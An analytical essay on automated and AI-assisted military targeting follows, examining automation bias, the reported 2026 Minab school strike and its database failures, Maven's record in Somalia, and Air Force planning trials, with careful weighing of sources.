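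Bainbridge concluded that a highly successful automated system, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. Armies are tempted to train operators less, since automation seems to make the job easier. Her argument fits Patriot better than Vincennes, where the operators had too much to do, though Rogers's new air-defence coordinator also had to use an unfamiliar procedure for the first time in combat.

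John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades, studied these problems for the Army after 2003. He found that crews had learned rote drills and trusted the automation uncritically, and he recommended changing both the operator's role and the training. The Army revised the software and procedures and offered more demanding instruction. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley still thought the Army had not dealt properly with the training problem. He argued that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, regardless of the rules on human control.

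Some officers draw a different lesson from air defence. Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, imagines a US destroyer near a disputed reef in the South China Sea. Its captain has set Aegis to wait for human permission, and supersonic missiles hit the ship less than five seconds after the alarm. She argues that policymakers have wrongly assumed both that there will be time for human judgement and that people judge better than machines. She is probably right about that attack, because nobody can weigh evidence in five seconds. But Rogers had nearly four minutes, and an automatic launch would have been no safer for the Tornado, which the computer had already misclassified.

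### From fixed rules to learned models

Engineers wrote the rules in Aegis and Patriot by hand, whereas a modern classifier learns its rules from examples. People face almost the same difficulties with both, including the loss of practice. A "launcher" label can hide weak evidence just as an "F-14" label can, and a crew without a network connection still cannot consult anyone else.

Faults are easier to find and correct in written rules than in a learned classifier. Fogarty's team could look up the rule by which Aegis automatically labelled certain fast, high-flying aircraft as assumed enemies. It applied only above 55,000 feet and 1,150 knots, about three times the airliner's speed, so they could be certain that it had not caused the airliner's label. The British inquiry could likewise identify which of Patriot's criteria were too broad, and an engineer could narrow them. A learned classifier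 has no such rules to read, so its developers have to infer what it responds to by testing it on many examples, and retraining it to fix one mistake may introduce another.

Learned models may also make some of the old mistakes less often. A model trained on thousands of flights might recognise an airliner's climb, or a jet returning to base, in cases that rules based on a few speed and direction limits would miss. But training on peacetime traffic might not prepare it for a delayed airliner flying over a gun battle, or a damaged jet returning with a dead transponder.

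## Databases, staffing and tempo: the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, American missiles destroyed the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. US intelligence analysts had years to identify the school, whereas the crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries had a few minutes at most to identify a moving aircraft.

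*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg report that appeared in the Los Angeles Times in September, gives the most detailed account of what went wrong. Bloomberg interviewed officials involved in an internal investigation that the Pentagon has not released. The officials spoke anonymously and said there were limits on what they could share. Satellite images and missile fragments support some of the steps described below, but others depend on the word of people whom outsiders cannot question.

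Counts of the dead differ. In early April the prosecutor in Minab listed 156 dead: 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, quotes this list beside Bloomberg's figure of 123 children. Iranian sources also give a figure of 168. Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of Iranian television, reports it as the total number of dead, but Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, cites Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 teachers. The figure of 168 children may come from confusing the total with the number of children, which most counts put at about 120.

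There is little doubt that the United States fired the missiles. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a US cruise missile that Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Bloomberg reports two missiles, while Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab* reports at least three. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump at first suggested that Iran was responsible, and said in July that nobody would ever be able to say what happened.

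### A school listed as a naval base

The school was less than 100 yards from a naval installation of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful of Iran's armed forces, and had once been inside the same compound. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International study of satellite images, which found that the wall between them was built between 2013 and 2016. The two sites had separate entrances by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. Anyone can buy such images. The school was also easy to find online. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

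The US military's target database still listed the site as an IRGC facility. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), people familiar with the investigation said an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and noted them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official database. Others reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody updated the entry.

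CNN's sources also described a separate surveillance tool that had picked up changes at the compound. This supports the account, although both outlets may have spoken to the same people. The analyst's wording is less clear. A remark that the site had become a school would have been a reason to take it off the list, rather than just to look again because something had changed.

The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Its more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. Minab was not the only place with old entries, as some of the target data for Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20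 years old.

From 2019, US systems held two conflicting representations of one building. The database entry could put it on a target list. The people who drew up the list had no way to come across the analyst's remark, which might have led them to remove the building. On a ship's bridge, the person who notices an odd bearing is within earshot of the person plotting it. Here, the analyst had noticed the problem years before the people who needed to know about it began their work.

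The age of the imagery doesn't fully explain the mistake. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The play markings were already visible in 2018. If both dates are right, even the outdated imagery may have shown a school. The imagery may have been too coarse to show the markings, or reviewers who had read the database entry first may have seen what they expected.

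### The last days before the strike

Former military leaders told Albergotti that the compound would have been a deliberate target, which staff choose in advance. It probably came from a list that US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters for operations in the Middle East, had built over decades. People briefed on the preliminary inquiry said that Centcom produced the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) repeats this account from the New York Times, but wrongly presents it as the Pentagon accepting responsibility.

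In February the Trump administration wanted an assault that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Negotiations had collapsed shortly before, leaving staff only days to assess and approve the targets, according to The New Indian Express. The IRGC's navy was a high priority for Centcom. Staff put the Minab site into Maven with the other candidates, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day.

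Officials said Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. The Decoder also cites earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude, then part of Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but this does not establish what role, if any, Claude played in choosing the school.

The target then went through the usual human reviews, and the officials said that confidence in its military status stayed high throughout. Vetting, which checks whether the intelligence about a target is accurate, could have tested that confidence, but US doctrine makes it optional. Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone began formal vetting. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip vetting for the first day of a campaign. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers would normally have looked at the targets again in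 the last 24 to 48 hours. If something seemed odd, they could have asked for software to compare old and new images pixel by pixel, but nobody has established whether they did.

According to CNN's sources, as Aydogan summarises their account, the Pentagon's target-development platform displayed alerts that information needed re-verifying, but commanders who wanted to move quickly set them aside. Much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first, so fixed sites like this one were largely unverified. One source said, "It was obviously old info."

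This is hard to reconcile with the September account, in which some Centcom personnel expected Maven to flag stale information. The alerts may have appeared in a different program or to different people, but anyone who saw them cannot have been waiting for Maven to give the same warning.

A civilian-harm team would have asked who lived and worked at the site. Such teams map the civilian surroundings of a target, estimate how many noncombatants are present and suggest ways to attack that are less dangerous for them. The Pentagon expanded this work after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, later cut several of the teams by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people altogether. Centcom's team went from ten people to one.

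Nobody from that team reviewed the Minab site. The officials blamed both the cuts and a decision not to involve the team in planning. The rules did not require a review by the team, although such reviews had become routine.

### The dispute over Maven

Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding weaknesses in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was the cause. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data, but said that users of tools like Maven often come to expect things of them that the contract does not cover.

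Palantir's denial and the officials' criticism can both be true. The officials complained that staff relied on Maven too much, which could happen even if the software worked as designed. Suppose one record in 20 is wrong. A reviewer who believes that the software catches nine in ten wrong records, and never flags a correct one, will think an unflagged record has about a 0.5 per cent chance of being wrong. If the software makes no such check, the chance is still 5 per cent. Palantir reportedly added a check of this kind after the strike.

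In March, Albergotti's sources blamed people rather than AI, particularly the thousands who collect intelligence and build target lists. He added that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school. His sources are persuasive about where the error began, because the wrong entry existed long before Maven became central to US operations. His claim about AI is weaker, because it describes what software might have found if someone had used it to check, while the software Centcom was using left the school on the list.

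In November, former officials made a similar defence in O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. They said the systems had largely done what their programmers intended, but the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. The systems' role is hard to separate from the people's, however, because people chose the pace of the attack and software made that pace possible by shortening the preparation.

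Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. The officials' accounts do not contradict him. The people with that authority mistakenly believed the site was a naval facility, so they did not know there was a reason to refuse the strike.

### Removing one failure at a time

A good test of a systems explanation is whether the strike would still have happened if only one of the things that went wrong had gone right. Finding several failures is not enough, because investigators who look hard enough after an accident will always find them.

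| Failure | Evidence | If this alone had gone right |
|---|---|---|
| The 2019 remark did not reach the target database | Reported by unnamed people | Probably no strike, provided someone followed it up |
| Later reviewers did not correct the entry | Reported by unnamed people | Probably no strike |
| Nobody vetted the target properly | Unclear whether vetting took place | Probably no strike if vetting used a recent image, but little effect if it used the old entry |
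| Commanders set aside alerts about old data | Reported by unnamed people and hard to reconcile with another account | Probably no strike, provided someone looked at the site again |
| Staff had only days to approve the targets | The scale of the attack is public, but unnamed officials are the source for its effect on checking | Uncertain, because the entry had been wrong for years |
| The civilian-harm team did not review the site | Reported by unnamed officials | Uncertain, according to Bloomberg |
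| Staff expected Maven to flag stale data | Reported by unnamed officials, while Palantir disputes that this was its job | Uncertain, because someone would still have had to check the data |

The first four rows are the strongest candidates. In each, newer information about the building would have reached someone who could take it off the list. More time would not necessarily have helped, since several reviews had already missed the error before anyone was in a hurry. Preparing the list by hand would not have corrected the entry either. A slower staff might have attacked fewer sites and, by luck, never reached the school.

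The staff cuts made the schedule more damaging. Suppose it takes half an hour to check one site against a recent image and a map of local schools. Checking 1,000 sites would take 500 hours. Ten people on 12-hour shifts could finish in just over four days, while one person would need six weeks. The half-hour is a guess, and not every target was a building, but ten people could have fitted this check into the last days before the war, which would have been impossible for one person. Ten people could also have started on the fixed sites months earlier.

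An inquiry confined to the officer who approved the strike would have missed nearly all of this. Investigators would have found that the database listed the target as military, that the target had passed legal review, and that the officer's colleagues were confident about it. They might have recommended a reprimand or better training. They would have had little reason to search an unconnected tool for a remark from 2019, and the next officer would have faced the same database with its other outdated entries. Bateson's advice to draw the boundary so that it leaves nothing inexplicable would extend the investigation to that analyst and to whoever decided which sites to update last.

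Only the military could remedy the main weakness in these judgements, which is that outsiders don't know how many other database entries were wrong. The same old data and the same rush presumably affected hundreds of targets that really were military, so outsiders can't tell whether Minab was an unlucky exception or one of several errors, and the one that killed the most children.

### Choices behind the failures

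The officials told Bloomberg that the strike resulted from many small decisions rather than one catastrophic one. A phrase like "compressed schedule" leaves out who compressed it, but people chose the size of the opening attack, put fixed sites last in the queue for updating, and left the civilian-harm team out of the planning. The officials who describe a system failure work for the institution whose leaders made those choices.

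Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, accepts much of the systemic explanation. He described targeting as a career field that had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and said that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. But he also said, according to The Decoder, that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. A shortage of targeting specialists makes verification harder, but commanders who know about the shortage can attack fewer targets.

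On 17 September, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, Hindustan Times reports. They said the US had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Kayhan's *پنتاگون در ساعات اول حمله میناب از نقش آمریکا آگاه بود* quotes them as saying that the US knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. Kayhan is a partisan Iranian newspaper, but the quotation is consistent with the wording in the American press.

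The UN findings are not binding. A White House spokeswoman replied that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. Iran says it has submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries.

To find a particular commander reckless, a court would need evidence that the commander knew of the risk. CNN's account of the alerts therefore matters more than the other reported failures. If a commander saw a warning that the information was years out of date and approved the strike anyway, the database's design does not explain that choice.

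The commander would have a partial defence. If much of the intelligence was more than ten years old, alerts probably appeared beside a large share of the targets and so would not have helped anyone find the one school among them. But the commander could have inferred from the alerts that the fixed sites as a group were unverified. Planners could have postponed strikes on those sites until someone had looked at recent images. Waiting would have made it harder to hit Iran before it could respond, which was the aim. However, the building had been in the same place for years, so someone could have checked it well before the attack.

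In September, Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth that connects the strike to the cuts in civilian protection and the removal of the military's most senior lawyers. The accusation is political, and its causal claim is weaker than the one about the alerts, because Bloomberg found it unclear whether a civilian-harm review would have raised doubts about the site. But someone who removes a safeguard is responsible for the added risk, whether or not it would have saved this school.

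An inquiry is less likely to identify such choices if its investigators don't set out to find them. The Army investigated an Iranian drone attack that killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait on 1 March. Officers had told the Associated Press that two generals went ahead with the plan to station troops there despite knowing that the port lacked defences against drones. According to WSOC-TV's *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses*, an official said that the investigators concentrated on the facts and circumstances, and that an inquiry into wrongdoing would have required a different approach. The investigators recommended no disciplinary action. A report on Minab could similarly describe every failed safeguard without establishing who had a duty to maintain it.

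Cooper appointed an Air Force general from outside Centcom to lead the Minab investigation so that it would be independent. The general's team submitted its work in April, and Centcom then began reviewing it. In October, Hegseth's advisers were telling Pentagon personnel that the report would stay unpublished until after the 3 November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which draws on The Atlantic, reported that the Pentagon had still not given the causes of the strike.

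A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it. In October the Pentagon still described the investigation as ongoing, although officials had said a month earlier that it had been all but complete for several months.

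## Whether human-machine targeting strikes more accurately

A single strike like the one on the Minab school cannot show whether forces with automated aids hit the wrong target more often than forces without them. That comparison requires counts of how many strikes hit something the staff had misidentified, how many civilians those strikes harmed, and how many real targets the staff missed, both in operations that used the aid and in similar operations that did not.

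These measures can give different results. Suppose a division makes 100 strikes in a month without an aid, and 10 of them hit the wrong object. With an aid it makes 300 strikes, and 21 hit the wrong object. The share of wrong strikes has fallen from 10 to 7 per cent, but their number has risen from 10 to 21. Missed targets are harder to count, because an army may never learn about a launcher it failed to find.

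### Maven in Somalia

The US air campaign in Somalia allows a rare public comparison of strikes before and after the arrival of Project Maven's computer vision in December 2017. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compares the two years before and after, using records from Airwars, which monitors civilian harm. The figures below come from a summary of that analysis, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for deaths per strike, which are calculated from the two rows above them.

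| Measure | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, but strikes also more than doubled. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths therefore correspond to the increase in strikes, and about 19 to the increase in deaths per strike.

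The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weak. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, a gap this large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time.

The rules had also changed in March 2017, when President Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before that, commanders needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Afterwards they could attack anyone they judged to be a member of al-Shabaab, the main insurgent group, whereas for most of the Obama years the person also had to threaten the United States, according to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*. Lower-ranking officers could now approve strikes. Two sources date the escalation in strikes to months before Maven arrived. Amnesty International's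 *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) reports a dramatic increase after the March directive, and ACLED, which tracks armed conflicts, dates the escalation from July 2017.

The looser rules explain why the campaign grew, but they don't fully explain the difference between the two periods, because they were already in force for nine months of the "before" period. US Africa Command (AFRICOM), which runs the campaign, counted 35 strikes in 2017, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019). Comparing only those nine months with the two years after Maven's arrival would keep the main rule the same, but the nine months had too few strikes to detect anything but a large change.

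The kind of target may also have changed. AFRICOM officials attributed the rise in strikes to Somali forces becoming more capable and fighting more often. Strikes that support troops near a village may endanger more civilians than strikes on a commander's car on an empty road, regardless of how staff find the targets. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes an investigation of 884 US and coalition air operations in four countries. The investigation linked civilian deaths to the rules for authorising strikes and found especially heavy losses at night and in the early morning.

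Even the number of strikes is uncertain. *Back Again* (2023), a study that used Airwars data, counted 329 likely US strikes on al-Shabaab and al-Qaeda in Somalia, of which AFRICOM had claimed only 245. If outsiders missed more of the harmless strikes in one period than in the other, the rate of harm would appear to change even if targeting had not.

But the growth in strikes may itself be partly due to Maven, which was meant to find more targets and speed up the targeting cycle. If it did so in Somalia, it contributed to some of the 35 deaths that correspond to extra strikes, even if each strike was as accurate as before. If commanders would have made those strikes anyway, the deaths were not due to Maven. Telling these possibilities apart would require knowing which strikes used Maven, which the Pentagon rarely discloses.

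In her book *Project Maven*, Katrina Manson reports that the software's first models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy, and at times less than 10 per cent, in new terrain under uncertain conditions. Engineers had trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so the models may have been more accurate there. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating the software, told Manson the campaign was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars.

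In reply to the analysis, a Palantir spokesperson said that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The article contains no response from the Pentagon. Shabibi is right that the Somalia figures don't support the claim that Maven made strikes more accurate, but they also don't show that it made strikes less accurate.

### The Air Force's planning trials

The most favourable published results come from three trials the US Air Force ran in Las Vegas in 2025, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software developers watched air battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft during a fight, and spent a week or two building tools for them.

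| Trial | Task | Reported speed | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Decide which actions against an object are possible, permitted and desirable | Teams with software decided seven times faster | Software made about as many errors as people |
| DASH 2 | Match weapons to identified targets | Software made ten plans in eight seconds, people three in 16 minutes | Software was about as accurate as people |
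| DASH 3 | Build longer plans with several steps | Software took under a minute, people about 19 minutes | 97% of the best tool's plans were usable, against 48% of people's |

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes the first trial, in which battle managers worked through a combat scenario with their existing tools, then similar scenarios with the new software. The software produced three times as many valid solutions. But everyone used the software second, so practice could account for some of the gain in speed. Giving half the crews the software first would have separated the effect of practice from that of the software.

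How much faster the software was in the second trial depends on the calculation. Sixteen minutes is 120 times as long as eight seconds. Breaking Defense (2025) compared the time per plan and got a 400-fold difference. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the Air Force team behind the trials, put it at 16-fold. All three figures show that the software was much faster, but none measures how long a crew needed to find out which plans would work.

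Checking a machine's recommendations could take a crew a long time. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). In one case only 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, although officials said that a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 per cent. If 30 per cent of 6,000 solutions were invalid, the crew would have to avoid 1,800 of them. Checking all 6,000 at 30 seconds each would take 50 hours. Software can rank the solutions so that the crew checks only a few, but the result then depends on the ranking.

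Major General Robert Claude, who sat on the team that ran the trials, was more cautious than the press release. He said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". One plan, for example, chose an infrared weapon without allowing for cloud. He expected later versions to account for such factors, but thought that a person would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

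The third trial, in which seven developer teams worked with American, Canadian and British operators, had the most impressive result. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", twice the share for people's plans. Breaking Defense (2026) also reports that at least one algorithm made fewer errors than the human planners.

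The comparison is between the best of several tools and people's overall performance. An air force could reasonably buy the best tool, but part of its lead in one trial may be luck, and only a second trial with new problems would show how much. If trained crews produced usable plans less than half the time, the problems may have been unusually hard, or the crews may have lacked colleagues and tools they normally rely on.

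It is also unclear whether the third trial tested the weakness that Claude had described. The simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers added some of its effects, such as closed airfields and delays, by hand. A tool could handle these effects and still send an infrared weapon into cloud.

The Air Force organised the trials and assessed the results itself. Its 711th Human Performance Wing, a research unit, collected the data on operators in the second trial. The official accounts give the number of developer teams (five, seven and seven) but not the number of battle managers, and they don't explain how evaluators decided that a plan was usable. Without these details, outsiders can't calculate how precise the 97 and 48 per cent figures are.

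For targeting, the main limit of these trials is the software's task, which in the second trial was to choose weapons for targets that someone had already identified. If the "launcher" had actually been a fuel tanker, a good tool would still have produced an excellent plan for destroying it. The trials are good evidence that software can help a staff plan faster and some evidence that it can help them plan better, but they are not evidence that the staff would attack the right targets.

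### People and machines together

The quality figures from all three trials measure what the software produced, not what crews decided after seeing it. Experiments in other fields suggest that a crew using a tool that scores 97 per cent may do worse than the tool itself.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments for *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do worse than the better partner on tasks that involved choosing among options, and its results tended to be better when people had to create something. It tended to outperform both partners when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

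An analyst using an aid can be more accurate than the analyst alone but less accurate than the aid alone. Suppose the analyst alone identifies 70 of 100 vehicles correctly and the aid alone identifies 90. The analyst reviews the aid's labels and reverses 20 of them, six that were wrong and 14 that were right. If reversing a wrong label always corrects it, the pair gets 90 + 6 − 14 = 82 right, which is 12 more than the analyst alone and eight fewer than the aid alone.

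Whether this matters depends on the decision an army faces. If it will use people in any case, it needs to know whether the aid improves their work, and the average result is encouraging. If it is considering letting software act alone, the comparison between people using the aid and the aid alone matters more. Even then, counting correct labels treats all mistakes as equal, when an analyst who wrongly rejects 14 launchers but saves six families may have made the better set of errors.

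The DASH tasks fall partly into each of Vaccaro's categories. Choosing a weapon from a list is a decision, whereas building a long plan is partly creative. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the third trial, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her crew something to build on. A crew that improves a draft could do better than one that only accepts or rejects it. The Air Force could show whether this happens by publishing three scores from the same problems, for people alone, software alone, and the plans that people chose or revised with the software.

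Later reports describe other kinds of gains. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports that the Air Force observed faster decisions and better teamwork between people and software in another trial. Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes a trial that measured operators' workload. A lower workload could leave people more attention for checking, but researchers would have to measure whether they caught more errors.

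### How a wrong strike can count as a success

In war, an army learns how well its targeting works mainly through the assessment phase. In the orchard case, the staff assesses the damage to the burning vehicle, but nobody is required to check again whether it was a launcher, so if it was a tanker, the staff may still record a launcher destroyed.

Suppose a division destroys 100 vehicles that its targeting aid labelled as launchers, but 20 were tankers. The staff receive evidence of the mistake in only four cases, perhaps from relatives or journalists. The records will then show the aid to be 96 per cent precise when it is actually 80 per cent precise. A commander who believes the records may shorten the reviews. If engineers use the records to retrain the classifier, the training data will include 16 tankers labelled as launchers, and the classifier may give the next tanker a higher launcher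 score.

A drone strike in Somalia on 1 April 2018 shows how little a staff may know about the people it has killed. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) describes how a US task force watched people get into a pickup truck and logged each as an "adult male". The strike killed Luul Dahir Mohamed, who was 22, and her four-year-old daughter, Mariam. The task force had mistaken them for one man, and it never established how many people it had killed. A Pentagon inquiry acknowledged that a woman and child had died but found that the staff had followed standard procedures. The mistake may have been entirely human, but if software had made it, it would have counted as a correct identification in a record that listed only "vehicle destroyed".

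Maven's role is clearer in a case from Syria. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is true, the attack was a disaster, but it would still count as a success if Maven were judged only on whether it finds vehicles that people overlook.

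The standard of proof for civilian harm also affects what an army learns. AFRICOM attributes harm to a strike only if the evidence makes that more likely than not. *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the command applied this test to claims that strikes near the Somali town of Jamaame in November 2025 had killed 10 to 12 civilians, and found the evidence insufficient. That may be correct, since there was also ground fighting in the area, but AFRICOM has previously acknowledged civilian harm in Somalia after first denying it. Anyone measuring a targeting aid's accuracy should record such a case as unknown, not as a strike without civilian deaths.

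Looser targeting rules can also hide errors. Experts told The Intercept (2020) that under the relaxed standards in Somalia, the military might count more of the civilians it killed as combatants. A staff could then report fewer errors because it had changed what counts as one.

Outsiders now have less to check these judgements against. In 2025 AFRICOM stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm after its strikes. Its commander at the time, General Michael Langley, said the command was still "very transparent" and that anyone could report harm on its website, according to Capital FM's *AFRICOM still ‘very transparent’, Langley says amid casualty disclosure concerns* (2025). By 1 December 2026 the command had counted at least 104 strikes in Somalia that year, as DeCamp reports in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026). Anyone repeating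 the Maven comparison for these strikes would need other sources to find out whom they killed.

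## Designing and testing the whole system

Engineers usually test an automated aid by itself, running it on images whose contents they know and counting its mistakes. Pfaff mapped how the members of a targeting staff depend on one another. He wants armies to judge people, software and data together by their *fit*, his term for how well they suit the environment in which they have to fight.

### Pfaff's three measures

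| Measure of fit | What it asks | Pfaff's indicators | A possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representational | Does the picture match the ground, and can people understand it? | Accuracy at a useful level of detail, low demands on power and radio links, room for new data, detection of anomalies, visible uncertainty, intelligibility | Park launchers and fuel tankers in known places and compare them with the staff's picture |
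| Inferential | Do people and software form sensible explanations? | Plausibility, consistency with existing knowledge, attention to what matters now, usefulness for action | Show the staff an ambiguous vehicle and record which explanations they consider |
| Adaptive | Do decisions turn out well, and does the staff learn from them? | Quality of decisions, response to feedback, readiness to reconsider goals and alternatives | Move the launchers into barns halfway through and time how long the staff takes to notice |

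The tests in the last column are illustrations, but Pfaff does describe how a staff might score plausibility. The staff lists competing explanations, including that nothing unusual is happening. People then score how far each explanation accounts for the evidence, ignores it or contradicts it. In the orchard case, the radio traffic could be explained by a launcher or by a tanker parked 500 metres from one, because the intercept was accurate only to 800 metres. The missile arm in the second drone image is much stronger evidence against the tanker. The exercise takes a few minutes and keeps the tanker explanation on record. Pfaff would have the staff rescore every explanation in each cycle and track how the scores change.

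Some of his indicators are ordinary statistics. For anomalies he suggests the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity:

F1 = (2 × hits) ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

The earlier list of 585 flagged objects has an F1 score of 180 ÷ 685, or 0.26. Raising the threshold to leave only 53 objects increases the score to 0.56, but the shorter list misses 57 of the 100 targets. F1 gives a miss and a false alarm equal weight, so a commander who considers one nine times as bad as the other needs a different score.

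### What fit adds to a record of reliability

Pfaff contrasts fit with *computational reliabilism*, which bases trust on signs that a system produces accurate results. These signs are technical checks of the model, good performance in varied conditions, a history of successes and failures, and experts' judgement of the model's assumptions. He objects that past performance offers little assurance in a new situation, and that an accurate output may still be useless.

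In war, the enemy tries to create new situations. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Livingstone that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. A targeting aid with an excellent record against uncovered vehicles could do badly a month after the enemy starts using camouflage netting.

Pfaff concedes that a reliability record is suitable for judging classifiers, though not plans or forecasts of enemy intentions. Mistaking a tanker for a launcher is a classification error, so accuracy figures are still needed here, and measures of fit should supplement them.

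A good overall fit, in which people catch the model's mistakes, may make up for poor accuracy in some uses but not in others. A classifier that is right about 60 per cent of the time may be good enough to choose where a drone looks next, since a mistake wastes a few minutes. It isn't good enough to fill a queue of strikes when reviewers have three minutes to check each one. Pfaff counts accuracy among his indicators but sets no minimum for it, so a high score for clarity could hide a low one for accuracy. An army could prevent this by setting a minimum for each indicator and never averaging the scores.

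A system could also meet two of his standards and still do harm. He calls a fit good enough if it is better than any competitor's, but a force could adapt faster than its enemy and still hit schools, so civilian harm needs its own limit. He also wants *cognitive resonance*, a term he takes from Attila Putnoki and Tamás Orosz for how closely recommendations match a decision-maker's preferences and expectations. The mistaken "F-14" label on the Vincennes matched the crew's expectations very well. A test should therefore include cases where the decision-maker starts out wrong, and count how often the system helps them notice the mistake.

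An army can measure some kinds of fit before combat. Representational fit is the easiest to measure, because the organisers of an exercise know where they put the launchers. Measuring inferential fit requires cases with more than one reasonable answer and judges who don't know which staff used the aid. Pfaff accepts that nobody can fully assess a decision until after a staff has acted on it, and adaptive fit also depends on whether the organisation wants to learn. In the Minab case, three sources quoted in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* said the first two stages of damage assessment were complete within a week. Months later, leaders had still not ordered the third stage, a standard review of the intelligence behind the strike, and better software would not have made them order it.

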